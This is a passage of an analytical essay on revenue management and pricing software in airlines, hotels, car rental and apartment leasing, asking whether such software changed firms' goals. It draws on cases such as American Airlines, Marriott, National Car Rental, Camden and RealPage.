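Crandall himself had probably always wanted to maximize revenue, with or without a computer. The Los Angeles Times' *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers* repeats a story he liked to tell, in which he replaced a night watchman with a guard dog to save money, then replaced the dog with a tape recording of barking. But American did change its measure of success, and a few hundred specialists now decided which callers could have a cheap seat.

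The company did reshape its product to suit the method, much as Winner's theory of reverse adaptation predicts. In Mak's simulations of the 150-seat plane, booking limits added 0.7% to revenue with three fare classes, 7.1% with five and 7.7% with seven, so an airline with good software has a reason to create more kinds of ticket. A Saturday-night rule makes a ticket worse for some passengers and saves the airline nothing, but it lets the airline sort customers. If airlines once cared about offering understandable fares, they gave that up fairly easily to make more money.

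### People Express

People Express, founded by Donald Burr, began flying from Newark in April 1981 with very low fares and few frills. The older airlines couldn't match its costs. In 1985 it spent 5.28 cents to fly a passenger one mile, when the industry average was 8.6 cents, according to Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* (1986). Then American introduced its Ultimate Super Saver fares, which let it match People Express's prices on a limited number of seats and keep charging business travelers much more for the rest.

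Burr later said that his company was profitable from the day it started until American targeted it with those fares, and that it then "tipped right over into losing $50 million a month". MIT OpenCourseWare uses his account to teach the power of revenue management.

Burr's figures don't fit very well with those reported in 1986. Time put the airline's losses in the first half of that year at an estimated $103 million, or about $17 million a month, though some months may have been much worse than others. The airline also had other problems. Analysts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The turbulence People Express flew into* blamed overly rapid expansion, late flights and poor service as well as tougher competition, and one of them thought the company had been in modest trouble for years. AirlineGeeks' *Grounded* (2025) adds the debt from buying other airlines, such as Frontier. Burr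 had also expanded into Atlanta and Dallas, where Delta and American were strongest. Texas Air took over People Express in 1986. Superior technology probably did contribute to the company's failure, though a founder may prefer that explanation to others. Time also described the big airlines' computerized reservation systems, which reached at least 20,000 travel agents, as a powerful competitive advantage that People Express lacked.

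An airline can be worse off because its rival has bought an optimizer. FlightGlobal published a simulation of two competing airlines in which the one with a yield management system earned 8.2% more than before and the one without it earned 1.4% less. An airline determined to offer everyone the same low fare would therefore earn less without changing anything it did. It could copy the method, accept lower profits or go out of business. If enough such airlines fail, competition changes the industry's aims, as it could among landlords.

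### Fuller planes

Planes have become much fuller under yield management, which suggests that it did not make airlines indifferent to empty seats. The load factor, the share of seats filled, was roughly 60% around 1980. On domestic flights, it was still below 70% in 1995 and reached about 85% in 2015, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. For domestic and international flights together, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics recorded 70.4% in the last three months of 2002, a bad time for air travel. Its *U.S Air Carrier Traffic Statistics through August 2026* reports that US airlines filled 82.0% of the seats on their scheduled flights between September 2025 and August 2026, and 82.4% in the year before.

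Airlines had trouble filling planes in the earlier period too. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Annual Passenger Plane Load Factor, World and United States, 1950-2021*, load factors declined steadily until the 1970s, when regulators still had to approve routes and fares. An airline that couldn't cut its fares had no very good way to sell its remaining seats.

Yield management is only one of several explanations for the rise in load factors. Airlines also reorganized their networks around hubs and faced fiercer competition, and leisure travelers, who can be flexible about when they fly, became a larger share of their customers. An airline can also raise its load factor by flying fewer or smaller planes. The timing further weakens the case for yield management, because American's system was complete by 1988 and most of the increase came after 1995. The national figures therefore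 show that the new objective was compatible with fuller planes, but they don't show that it caused them. Planes might have been even fuller if airlines had aimed to fill them.

A trial at Western Airlines gives better evidence of the software's own effect. Peter Belobaba, a researcher at MIT, used an automated system to set booking limits on selected flights and compared them with similar flights on which human controllers set the limits from experience. Mak reports that the automated flights consistently had higher revenue and higher load factors. Perhaps the controllers had been holding back too many seats. One would expect gains on both the new measure, revenue, and the old one, load factor, if the software improved the airline's methods without changing its goals. However, the controllers were already limiting discounts, so the trial did not compare the software with selling to everyone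 who asked.

The change is clearer in fares. After adjusting for inflation, the average full fare rose 57%, from 13.6 cents a mile in 1978 to 21.3 cents in 1990. Over about the same period, the average discount fare fell 18%, from 9 cents a mile to 7.4. The Los Angeles Times took these figures from Aeronomics, a yield management consultancy. Full-fare passengers went from paying about one and a half times as much per mile as discount passengers to paying nearly three times as much.

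Deregulation would have lowered some fares anyway, so the software was not solely responsible for the changes. But a system built to separate people who must travel from people who might would be expected to widen the gap between fares. Robert Cross, a consultant who sold yield management, argued that both groups gained. He said full-fare passengers did not subsidize the others as long as a discount ticket brought in more than the small cost of carrying one more person, because the surplus helped to pay for the flight. Full-fare passengers also benefited because an airline that protects seats can usually offer one at the last minute. An airline that filled its planes as early as possible would not provide that service, though it may or may not have been worth an extra 57%.

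### Overbooking and goodwill

Airlines had been using mathematics to fill seats well before Littlewood. Almost all of the quantitative research on reservations before 1972 dealt with overbooking, which means selling more tickets than there are seats because some passengers won't turn up. Airlines estimated, according to Donovan, that without overbooking a sold-out plane would leave with 15% of its seats empty.

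American Airlines' stated policy on overbooking differed from its practice long before it had an optimizer. When the researcher Marvin Rothstein joined the airline in 1960, some executives told him that it did not deliberately overbook, while others said that the whole industry did. According to INFORMS, Rothstein collected evidence that the second group was right.

The standard rule is to keep accepting reservations until the revenue from one more equals its expected cost. If too many people arrive, the airline has to pay for vouchers, meals and perhaps hotel rooms. Donovan thinks the greatest cost is the possible loss of customers' goodwill, but the airline receives no bill for that, so someone has to guess a figure and enter it.

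That guess can greatly change how much an airline overbooks. Suppose one more booking brings in $250, and turning a passenger away costs $600 in vouchers and hotels. If the airline counts only those costs, it should keep overbooking until the next booking has a 42% chance of forcing someone off the plane, because 42% of $600 is about $250. If it decides that each angry passenger also costs $650 in lost future business, the total is $1,250 and it should stop at 20%. The software works equally well with either figure. Managers under pressure to raise this quarter's revenue can find reasons to prefer the lower one, and it may take years for anyone to show they were wrong.

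The airline still has a reason to treat passengers well, but only up to the value of their future business. This is a milder problem than leaving goodwill out altogether, and it is different from ceasing to care about passengers.

JetBlue, by contrast, refused to overbook at the time Donovan was writing, which made passengers' confidence in their seats a constraint. Such a constraint is safer if nobody can estimate the cost of lost goodwill, but the airline loses money whenever a no-show leaves a seat empty. Donovan lists the policy's purposes as building customer loyalty, avoiding the expense of overbooking, and sparing passengers anxiety, so the policy doesn't prove that JetBlue had nobler aims.

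### The spiral-down effect

The software has so far succeeded in raising revenue. It can also fail to, and the failure is hard to see because its decisions shape the records it learns from.

Airlines have difficulty measuring demand because their booking records show only sales. If an airline closes a fare class after 76 bookings, the record shows 76, whether 77 people wanted that fare or 200. McGill and van Ryzin describe statistical methods for correcting this by estimating how many people the airline turned away.

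The spiral-down effect comes from a mistaken assumption about customers. Littlewood's rule treats full-fare and discount travelers as separate groups, and so assumes that the number of people who will pay $399 doesn't depend on whether a $250 ticket is on sale. Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010) call this somewhat unrealistic, since the chance of selling a full-fare ticket may well depend on whether a discount is available. Many people who would pay $399 if they had to will buy the $250 ticket if they can.

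Suppose that the airline in Donovan's example protects 80 seats, and that 80 people are willing to pay the full fare. Ten of them buy discount seats that are still open. The airline records 70 full-fare sales, concludes that demand has fallen, and protects only about 70 seats next time. With ten more discount seats on sale, a few more of the 80 buy one. The airline now records perhaps 65 full-fare sales and cuts its protection again. Each forecast looks accurate because the airline's response to it makes it come true. The operations researchers William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt analyzed this process mathematically in 2006 and showed how full-fare sales, protected seats and revenue could all keep falling.

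During a spiral-down, the planes may be full. Someone inferring the airline's goals from its choices, as McFadden did with California's highway agency, might conclude that it had gone back to valuing passengers over money, when it was still trying to maximize revenue and doing it badly. The airline might not detect the problem from its revenue opportunity score either. If it calculates "perfect knowledge" revenue from booking records that list people willing to pay $399 as $250 customers, its estimate of the maximum possible revenue will fall along with its actual revenue.

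An experienced analyst might notice and override the limits, but these systems are hard to understand. Reuters Events' *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance* describes an experiment in which an airline made massive changes to the demand forecasts for different groups of flights, yet the results differed by only 0.2%. The article calls this totally unintuitive, because higher forecasts should have led the system to hold back more seats for better-paying passengers. If managers can't tell why such a large change in the inputs makes so little difference, they will struggle to judge whether the software is doing what they want.

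### AI fare-setting at Delta

In July 2025 Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that AI was helping to set about 3% of the airline's domestic fares, and that Delta hoped to reach 20% by the end of the year. The software came from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. Older systems mostly decide how many seats to offer at each fare in a fixed set, while this kind of software can recommend the fare itself and revise it as conditions change.

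Three US senators wrote to Delta to ask whether it intended to charge each customer the most they would pay. Delta replied that it had never used personal data to set prices for individuals and had no plans to. It said the software used aggregated data to forecast demand for particular routes and flights, and was there to support the airline's own analysts. That same month, American's chief executive, Robert Isom, told investors that customers had to be able to trust his airline and that it would not use AI to trick them.

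Littlewood would have recognized Delta's account of what the software is for. Hauenstein had told investors earlier that the first results were very good for unit revenue, which is revenue per seat per mile flown, and Delta did not suggest a different objective in its reply to the senators. The argument was about the limits on how Delta could pursue that objective. A promise not to use personal data is a constraint, like JetBlue's refusal to overbook, and keeping it will cost Delta more if the software becomes good enough that Delta could profit from breaking it.

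## How hotels and car rental firms changed their measures of success

An empty hotel room, like an empty airline seat, earns nothing. Hoteliers used to describe their job as putting "heads in beds" and judged a hotel mainly by its occupancy. But occupancy is a flawed measure because a manager can nearly always raise it by cutting the price.

### From occupancy to profit

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the hotel industry turned to revenue per available room (RevPAR), which is the average room rate times occupancy. A hotel that lets 80% of its rooms at an average of $120 has a RevPAR of $96. Later, some owners began to prefer profit measures such as gross operating profit per available room (GOPPAR), which subtracts the costs of running the hotel.

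The three measures can produce different rankings of the same hotels. Two hypothetical hotels, the Station and the Harbor, have 100 rooms each. The Station lets 90 rooms at $100 to guests who book directly. The Harbor lets 70 rooms at $135 through travel websites that keep 20% of the price. Both spend $25 on cleaning and laundry for each occupied room, and $3,000 a night on costs that don't depend on the number of guests.

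| One night | Station | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 90% | 70% |
| Room revenue | $9,000 | $9,450 |
| RevPAR | $90.00 | $94.50 |
| Website commissions | $0 | $1,890 |
| Cleaning and laundry | $2,250 | $1,750 |
| Other costs | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Operating profit | $3,750 | $2,810 |
| GOPPAR | $37.50 | $28.10 |

The Station has higher occupancy and makes more money than the Harbor, but the Harbor has higher RevPAR. A chain that promoted managers on RevPAR would therefore promote the manager of the less profitable hotel.

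Profit measures don't generally favor fuller hotels, though. Suppose the Station could let 80 rooms at $110 instead of 90 at $100. Its revenue would fall by $200, but it would save $250 on cleaning and laundry, so its profit would rise by $50. A manager should therefore charge $110 if judged on GOPPAR but $100 if judged on RevPAR.

Revenue is a rougher proxy for profit in hotels than in the airlines that McGill and van Ryzin described, because each occupied room adds cleaning costs. Revenue per available room (RevPAR) also leaves out what guests spend on other things, such as dinner and parking. A casino may profit from giving rooms away if the guests gamble enough.

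If owners wanted profit all along, the two changes of measure only replaced one proxy for it with another. But the choice of measure also affects whose interests count. Many hotels are owned by one company and run by another, whose basic fee is usually a share of revenue. The operator can therefore gain from a higher RevPAR in a year when the owner's profit falls.

### Marriott and the revenue manager

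Marriott was the best-known early adopter of yield management. In the mid-1980s its chief executive, Bill Marriott, learned about the method from Robert Crandall of American Airlines. The company then built systems that forecast demand at each hotel and recommended how many rooms to offer at each rate. It also copied the airlines' practice of charging less to people who paid in advance and gave up the right to cancel. By the mid-1990s, Marriott credited yield management with an extra $150 million to $200 million in revenue a year.

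Hotel guests stay for different numbers of nights, so someone who books only a busy Tuesday can displace a guest who wanted Monday to Thursday. A hotel may therefore refuse a one-night booking even when it still has rooms, much as an airline may refuse a connecting passenger.

Before yield management, front-desk clerks, reservations staff and sales managers all had some freedom to quote a rate, though the general manager could overrule them. Hotels then gave much of that authority to a revenue manager, a job that barely existed in the industry before the 1980s. The sales staff who negotiated with groups probably had the most to lose.

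A sales manager might bring in a conference that wants 40 rooms on a Tuesday at $110 each, or $4,400 in all. The revenue manager forecasts that the hotel could otherwise sell 25 of those rooms to business travelers at $180 each, or $4,500. On room revenue alone, the hotel should turn the conference down. But if the conference would also bring $1,500 of profit from meals and meeting rooms, the hotel should take it. The sales manager may have argued for the right decision, perhaps because of a bonus for group bookings, and lost because the accepted measure left out profit from meals and meeting rooms.

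Specialists tend to see the change as an improvement in method. In *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, van Ryzin and Talluri (2005) point out that sellers have always had to decide what to charge and which offers to accept. They see the use of science and technology to make those decisions as new, with models handling the routine ones and analysts stepping in when something unusual happens. They call this a sort of "industrialization" of the process, and think most people are not good at the calculations, even with years of experience.

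That describes a correction to how firms pursued their goals, but it also changed who made the decisions. A clerk who used to take $30 off for an exhausted family at ten in the evening was acting on a value, though perhaps not the owner's. Once the computer lists which rates are open, the family pays the listed rate. This can happen without anyone at head office deciding that kindness to late arrivals is a bad idea.

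### Higher rates and lower occupancy

Research from Cornell gave hoteliers a reason to worry less about empty rooms. Cathy Enz, Linda Canina and Mark Lomanno used about 67,000 observations from 2001 to 2007 to compare American hotels with their competitive sets, the nearby hotels each regards as rivals. Hotels that charged more than their rivals had lower occupancy but higher revenue per available room (RevPAR), in every market segment from luxury to economy.

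Enz, Canina and Jean-Pierre van der Rest later studied more than 4,000 European hotels over ten years. They similarly found that hotels with rates somewhat above their rivals' had consistently higher RevPAR, as Hotel Online (2015) reported.

Raising prices could lower a hotel's RevPAR even where the Cornell pattern holds. Suppose that one hotel faces the beach and lets 70% of its rooms at $150, for a RevPAR of $105. Its neighbor faces a parking lot and lets 75% at $130, for a RevPAR of $97.50. These two hotels fit the pattern. But if the neighbor also charged $150, its occupancy might drop to 60% and its RevPAR to $90, because it would still lack a sea view.

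The comparison is also biased, because a hotel with a higher rate will have a higher RevPAR unless lower occupancy cancels the difference. The hotels in a competitive set can't all charge more than each other, and the comparison doesn't test what would happen if they all raised their rates together. They might all gain, though agreeing to raise rates could be illegal.

Skill is another possible explanation. Hospitality Net's *Rates Versus Occupancy* describes a Cornell report by Enz and Canina that covered more than 6,000 hotels and found that those pricing above their competitors were also better revenue managers. A hotel that charges a lot on busy nights and discounts on quiet ones could have both a high average rate and a high RevPAR. A competitor that matched its average rate without varying prices in the same way might not raise its own RevPAR.

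To measure how a price rise affects a hotel's bookings, researchers need to separate the effect of price from the effect of demand. Managers charge more when many people want to come, so in the raw data high prices often coincide with high bookings. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, separate the two effects by using managers' delays in changing prices. When demand rises, the pricing software quickly recommends a higher rate, but the manager may take days to adopt it. During those days, the hotel has the new demand at the old price. Comparing bookings before and after the manager adopts the higher rate gives an estimate of the effect of price alone.

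When the researchers left the software's recommendations out of their analysis, higher prices often seemed to increase bookings or barely reduce them. Including the recommendations gave believable estimates, in which higher prices discouraged guests from booking.

An owner who read the Cornell results and began to tolerate more empty rooms may therefore have been acting on a mistaken belief. The owner's goal wouldn't have changed, since they still wanted income.

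### What managers do with the software's advice

Hotel managers can often override the prices that software recommends, and their overrides can help show whether they have goals the software doesn't optimize for. A manager who cared about full rooms for their own sake should set prices below the recommendations more often than above them.

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same nine European hotels as in their earlier work. Eight are in resorts and one is in a city. They have about 50 rooms each, and families run most of them. Over about 14 months, the researchers collected almost six million daily observations of prices and recommendations, along with about 60,000 bookings. An outside company supplied the recommendations, which were designed to maximize revenue. A manager could accept them with one click, type in a different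 price on another screen, or do nothing.

Managers usually left the price unchanged when the recommendation changed. The recommendation for a particular room and date changed about once a week, while the manager changed the price about once every 35 days. When the old price had matched the old recommendation, 84% of price changes matched the new recommendation exactly. In the full data, managers overrode the recommendation in about a third of price changes.

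When managers entered their own price, they moved it in the recommended direction but only 72% as far. This was about equally true of increases and cuts, so the overrides didn't lean toward filling more rooms. A 1% change in the recommended price, up or down, also raised the chance of a price change by about 16%.

Managers were most willing to copy the largest changes. When a recommendation had moved by more than 10% and the manager acted on it, the manager copied it exactly 95% of the time. A manager who valued steady prices, perhaps for guests' sake, should have resisted those changes most, so that preference probably doesn't explain the 72% figure.

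Garcia and colleagues think the explanation is that managers are busy. The software company knows that managers ignore small changes, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The researchers estimate the exaggeration at about 20%, so if the best price rose by $10, the software would recommend an increase of about $12. Managers who suspect this will trim the recommended increase if they have time to think and otherwise accept it. This account depends on a model of how managers and the software company behave, because the researchers couldn't inspect the software.

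They also considered whether managers held back from changing prices because guests dislike it. Guests can't tell whether a manager copied a new price or worked it out. Yet in the model, working out a price takes the manager about ten times as much effort as copying one, which suggests that the main obstacle is the manager's time.

The managers' habits fit this explanation. In the median hotel, updating every price for the next two months means changing about 300 numbers. One manager did most of this work on Tuesdays and Saturdays and very little on Thursdays and Sundays, although the recommendations changed fairly evenly through the week. Garcia and colleagues found in their earlier paper that about 52% of all price changes came from managers accepting a whole week of recommendations for a room type at once.

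These managers don't lean toward lower prices, which is some evidence that they don't place much value on full rooms for their own sake. But a manager might value guests beyond what they pay for the room and also count the cost of serving them, and these two departures from the software's objective could cancel out. Suppose a manager values each guest at v dollars beyond the room rate and spends c dollars on serving each one. If bookings fall in a straight line as the price rises, the manager's best price is (c − v)/2 dollars above the one that maximizes revenue. With c at $25 and v at zero, the manager should charge $12.50 more than the software recommends. With both at $25, the manager should accept the software's price exactly, despite caring about something it ignores.

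Garcia and colleagues leave open whether the managers want revenue, profit, a good reputation or some mixture. In the earlier paper, they mention that a hotel short of cash might set low prices in the off-season to get enough bookings to stay solvent. They also suggest that the software company may weigh revenue more heavily than a hotelier would, and may suffer less if prices fluctuate too much.

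Managers had information that the software lacked. They might know, for instance, that the chef was away. The researchers estimate that this information was potentially more valuable than the software's, but that managers rarely took the time to use it. By their estimate, the existing arrangement avoided only 1% to 3% of the losses a hotel would suffer if it never changed its prices. Letting the software set prices by itself would avoid 4% to 36%, mostly because it would change them more often.

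An owner who only wanted income should therefore probably automate. Automation would prevent managers from acting on other goals, but these managers already passed up most chances to do so. They had formal authority over prices, but in practice the software determined most of the changes. A useful test would make overriding the software as easy as accepting its recommendation, with one button for "a little lower" and another for "a little higher", and record which one managers used.

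### National Car Rental

National Car Rental adopted revenue management when it was close to liquidation. In 1993 its owner, General Motors, took a $744 million charge against earnings because of National. *Revenue Management Saves National Car Rental* (Geraghty and Johnson, 1997) reports that National would close and 7,500 people would lose their jobs unless it could show a profit soon.

National introduced a set of models to manage its capacity, prices and reservations. The first version, in July 1993, had immediate results and returned the company to profit. A more advanced system followed in July 1994 and increased revenue by $56 million in its first year. General Motors sold National in April 1995 for an estimated $1.2 billion. Johnson worked for National, so this is partly the company's account of its own success.

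Car rental firms' equivalent of occupancy is fleet utilization, the share of cars out on rent. As with hotel rooms, renting out the most cars tonight may not bring in the most money. Suppose a rental office has one car left on Wednesday. A customer wants it for two days at $50 a day, but someone else might come on Thursday and take it for five days at $45 a day. By the same reasoning as Littlewood's rule, the office should keep the car idle on Wednesday if the chance of the longer rental is above 100/225, or about 44%. *Hertz Develops Yield Management System*, a summary of a 1995 paper by Carroll and Grimes, also explains that leaving a car idle for a day can bring in more money. Hertz divided such decisions among headquarters, regional managers and city managers.

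Geraghty and Johnson measure National's recovery in revenue and profit, which suggests that these mattered most to the company by then. But the older measure, fleet utilization, didn't disappear from the industry. In *5 Key Factors Driving Effective Rate Management*, Neudorff (2009) advised rental firms to raise their rates once they were sure of the utilization they wanted. This advice makes utilization a constraint that a firm has to meet before it pursues revenue. A firm might keep such a constraint because idle cars cost money, or only because its managers have always tracked utilization.

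National is a poor test of whether software changes goals, because so much else had changed. Lawrence Ramaekers, a specialist in rescuing failing companies, was its president from 1992 to 1995 (Auto Rental News, 2001), so he arrived before the company had its first models. General Motors needed a quick profit, and National's managers presumably wanted to keep their jobs. A firm in that position would probably look for revenue wherever it could, including through revenue management software. The new priorities may have been more a reason for adopting the software than a result of it.

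The sale doesn't show how much the software was worth either. In June 1994, a month before the advanced system was installed, Ramaekers said he expected National to sell for more than $1 billion, and by September General Motors had a preliminary agreement to sell it to a group of investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Checks Off on Sale of National Car Rental* (1994). The first version of the models may have helped make National worth that much, but Ramaekers's other changes may have helped too.

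Near-collapse can also change a firm's decisions without changing its goals. Say a rental office could earn an extra $400 by giving a regular customer's reserved car to someone else, but the customer would then take $650 of future business elsewhere. A healthy firm should refuse, but one with an even chance of closing before the customer returns should count the loss as only $325 and give the car away. Whether the firm treats its customers well again once it is safe is a better test of its goals than this decision, which an outside observer might take as a sign that it had stopped caring about them.

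National didn't stay safe for long. Good pricing can do little for a firm when few people want to rent cars, and the September 2001 attacks cut travel sharply. National's later parent, ANC Rental, filed for bankruptcy that November and agreed in 2003 to sell nearly all its assets for $290 million, according to Auto Rental News' *ANC Rental Corp. Signs Sale Agreement* (2003).

### Regular customers

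Hotels face the same conflict between tonight's revenue and future business, though usually with less at stake. A regular guest might spend 30 nights a year at a hotel at an agreed rate of $120, mostly when it has rooms to spare. After paying $25 a night for cleaning and laundry, the hotel earns $2,850 a year from this guest. On the night of a big concert, it could refuse the guest and sell the room to a stranger for $250, a gain of $130. Refusing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing the guest for a year by less than about 4.6 percentage points.

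Software that maximizes revenue for each night would refuse a returning guest whenever the room was likely to sell for more to someone else, unless the hotel added future business to the objective or imposed a constraint. Several chains guarantee rooms to their most frequent guests if they book far enough ahead, but this does nothing for someone who comes twice a year and might have come more often.

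There is some evidence that a hotel's prices affect demand after the day it sets them. Garcia and colleagues found that at one of the nine European hotels, high past prices seemed to discourage people still looking for a room, while at another the effect was the opposite. The researchers also estimated that about a third of customers at the largest hotel would put off booking in the hope of a better price. But these findings concern people shopping for a single stay, so they are weak evidence of whether a guest who felt cheated would return the following year.

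Supporters of revenue management accept that it has an image problem. Van Ryzin and Talluri write that customers love low airfares but resent it when a fare disappears within minutes, or when the person in the next seat has paid far less. This has made managers in other industries reluctant to adopt the methods. They reply that revenue management usually requires only better decisions within a business's existing pricing system, not a radical change in how it charges people. That is a fair answer for a hotel that already had weekend and weekday rates, but it is less reassuring to a guest whose hotel used to charge everyone the same.

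Hotels can also respond by being more open about their use of pricing algorithms. UNSW BusinessThink's *What really happens when tourists turn to algorithms for fair pricing?* reports on a study of 14 international hotel chains, all of which used pricing algorithms and none of which told guests. About 72% of the managers expected disclosure to have no effect on guests' satisfaction or to reduce it. In the researchers' tests, disclosure repeatedly made price differences seem less unfair. If this holds outside the tests, many hotels have been losing goodwill unnecessarily because their managers misjudged how guests would react.

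## How landlords came to accept empty apartments

Landlords, like hoteliers, used to talk about keeping "heads in beds", and many judged an apartment building mainly by how full it was. As with a hotel room, the rent lost while an apartment sits empty can't be recovered. But an apartment lease usually lasts a year, so a landlord who asks too little is stuck with the low rent for that long, while one who asks too much can lower the rent the next week.

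A landlord can therefore make more money by holding out briefly for a higher rent. Over a twelve-month lease, an 8.3% higher rent makes up for one month without a tenant. A landlord who expects to get 5% more by waiting can wait about 18 days before the lost rent exceeds the gain.

### From airlines to apartments

Archstone was the first big landlord to try yield management. In 1999 it approached Talus Solutions, a firm that had supplied Hyatt hotels. Together they built a program called Lease Rent Options. According to *The bottom line on revenue management*, a history of the software in the trade magazine Yield PRO, Archstone's chief executive, Scot Sellers, wanted a better system than having each building's staff effectively set its rents.

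Camden Property Trust, a Houston landlord with about 64,000 apartments, bought an early program called YieldStar, then sold it to the software company RealPage in 2002 in return for the right to use a later version. RealPage rebuilt the program around a pricing engine by Jeffrey Roper, whose company it bought in 2004.

Roper had been director of revenue management at Alaska Airlines when it and other big airlines began developing price-setting software in the 1980s. Competing airlines used shared software to show each other planned routes and fares before the public saw them. The US Department of Justice said this helped prevent price wars and may have cost passengers more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992. Eight airlines, including Alaska, eventually reached settlements or consent decrees and agreed to change how they used the technology. Federal agents took a computer and documents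 from Roper's office. He told ProPublica that he and the software's other creators had not realized they might be breaking antitrust law.

When he turned to apartments, Roper found managers pricing them "on a paper napkin", as he put it. His software estimated how a change in rent would affect the number of new leases, and recommended rents every day. The estimates required a lot of data, so he built a database from the records of RealPage's clients, including landlords who competed with each other.

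An early version of YieldStar did well in tests at some townhouses that Camden was renting out in Houston. The leasing staff wanted to offer a discount because the street behind the townhouses was closed while a grocery store was being built. YieldStar recommended higher rents. Kip Zacharias, a consultant who worked with Camden, remembers telling the staff to just try it, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected.

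Everyone presumably wanted the townhouses to earn more, and the staff just seem to have been wrong about how to do it. But the episode is poor evidence that the software could estimate the effect of a closed street. RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* gives road construction as an example of something a landlord may know about that the software doesn't take into account. Camden's usual rents may have been so low that the street hardly mattered.

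The industry has other stories like this. A property manager in Greenville, South Carolina, told her head office on a Friday that nobody would pay a recommended $50 increase. She called back on Monday to report that somebody had. People have less reason to repeat stories of failure. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, told ProPublica that steep recommended increases slowed leasing "to a crawl", and that her company eventually raised rents more gradually. She thought the staff had been right about some rents and wrong about others.

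### Camden's first year with the software

Camden tested the finished product at five properties in 2005. According to the trade magazine Multifamily Executive, staff rejected a recommended rent only twice during the early months, once because a competitor's figure was wrong and once because the software didn't account for employee discounts. At a property in Austin, occupancy rose by 10% and the average vacancy shortened by ten days, so the software didn't always make buildings emptier.

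Camden Property Trust had installed YieldStar nationwide by the end of 2005. Its occupancy was 94.9% in the third quarter of 2006, down from 96.1% a year earlier. Camden told investors that it had expected the decline because YieldStar's target was 95% (Camden Property Trust, 2006).

The 95% figure may not have come from the software, since YieldStar required the user to enter a desired occupancy, according to Yield PRO. Tom Toomey, who ran another large landlord, United Dominion, doubted that this was the best approach, because he might guess wrong. The 95% that Camden now treated as a target was also an old figure, which David Hannan, an executive at a Houston developer, had learned as a minimum. He told Multifamily Executive that his generation "grew up worshipping the occupancy gods" and learned that a building less than 95% full was failing.

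Camden's fall in occupancy may also have had other causes. Camden Property Trust told investors in early 2006 that hurricanes Katrina and Rita had brought more than 150,000 evacuees to Houston. Some arrived in time to fill apartments in the third quarter of 2005, so the 96.1% figure may have been unusually high.

In Multifamily Executive's *In the Back Office, Revenue Management Software is Causing a Revolution*, Camden's chief executive, Ric Campo, said that the share of apartments whose tenants leave in a year had also risen, by around 15 percentage points in 2006. He said this had added $2.5 million to turnover costs, but revenue had gone up by $12.5 million. Campo put the gain from "driving revenue and pushing people out" at $10 million, and said this showed that filling apartments should not always come first.

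Camden Property Trust gave investors lower turnover figures at the time. It reported turnover of 67% in the first nine months of 2006, up from 59% a year earlier, and later put the increase for the last three months at six points. A rise of eight points from 59% is an increase of about 14%, so Campo or the magazine may have confused percentages with percentage points.

If turnover rose by eight points across all of Camden's apartments, about 5,000 more households moved out that year, and Camden made roughly $2,000 for each one. If it rose by 15 points, Camden made about $1,000 for each. A landlord that valued letting people stay in their homes at more than that should have been less aggressive.

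Revenue at properties that Camden had owned throughout the comparison period rose by 7.4% in 2006, but not all of this growth was due to the software. Camden had forecast growth of about 4.75%, with only a modest contribution from YieldStar, and its pilot of the software had raised revenue by 1% to 2%. The market was also strong, and Camden's properties had 30% more traffic from prospective tenants in the first nine months of 2006 than a year earlier. By late 2007, when Camden was using the same software, it was telling investors that revenue had fallen short of expectations, mainly because people were renting single-family houses instead.

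When ProPublica reminded Campo of his remark about pushing people out, he said it "sounds awful" and doesn't reflect how he or Camden sees renters today. He said customers were the most important part of the business. But he also defended the software, comparing it to using a computer instead of a typewriter, so he may regret the phrase and still think the decision it described was right. If Camden had come to care more about keeping tenants, it would probably give up some income to keep them, for example by offering smaller increases on lease renewals.

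### The move from 97% to 95%

A landlord with more than 40,000 apartments had kept occupancy at 97% or 98% in markets where it was a leader, then lowered it to 95%. Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, described the change on a 2017 call with investors. He said it was at first "very hard for executives to accept" that they could earn more at 94% or 96% occupancy, and that the lower level would once have made management uncomfortable.

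If the company started at 97.5% occupancy, a rent increase of about 2.6% would have made up for the extra vacancies, because 97.5 divided by 95 is 1.026. To increase revenue by 3% or 4%, as Winn said it did, the company needed to raise its average rent by considerably more.

| Starting occupancy | Rent increase needed at 95% to break even | For 3% more revenue | For 4% more revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
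| 97% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 97.5% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| 98% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 7.3% |

From the midpoint, the company gained 1.2 to 1.6 times the old monthly rent, every month, for each additional empty apartment. Even executives who thought an occupied apartment was worth a full month's rent on top of the rent itself should have accepted the change. So their decision doesn't show that they had stopped caring about full buildings.

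All of this assumes the new policy caused the whole increase in revenue. Winn ran the company selling the software, and the remarks ProPublica quotes don't compare this landlord with similar ones. If rents in the landlord's cities were rising 3% anyway, it could have taken in 3% more while staying 97.5% occupied, and the extra vacancies would have earned it little or nothing.

The figures give some reason to suspect this. Taken at face value, they mean that the company lost only 0.4% to 0.5% of its tenants for each 1% increase in rent. A landlord maximizing revenue would keep raising rents until another 1% would drive away about 1% of its tenants, so this one should probably have let occupancy fall well below 95%. Rising market rents may have produced part of the growth. Or perhaps the executives still had a limit on how many empty apartments they would accept, even for more money.

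They resisted at first, perhaps because they doubted the forecast, disliked leaving homes empty, or worried about explaining the vacancies to others. David Woodward, who ran the Laramar Group, another landlord, complained to Multifamily Executive that investors always asked about occupancy when they should have asked how much of its potential rent a building collected.

RealPage argued that occupancy was a poor proxy for income, an argument that could appeal only to landlords who already wanted income. Its report on student housing (RealPage, 2018) called it "short-sighted" to offer discounts in pursuit of 100% occupancy, because doing so assumes that filling more beds always raises net operating income (revenue minus the cost of running the property).

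### How recommendations became working targets

A landlord's executives can accept a forecast while its leasing staff keep working as before. The Department of Justice's amended complaint of January 2025, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes how RealPage allegedly got its recommendations used in daily work. The government supports many of its allegations with quotations from RealPage's training materials and internal messages, but it chose those quotations to win a case.

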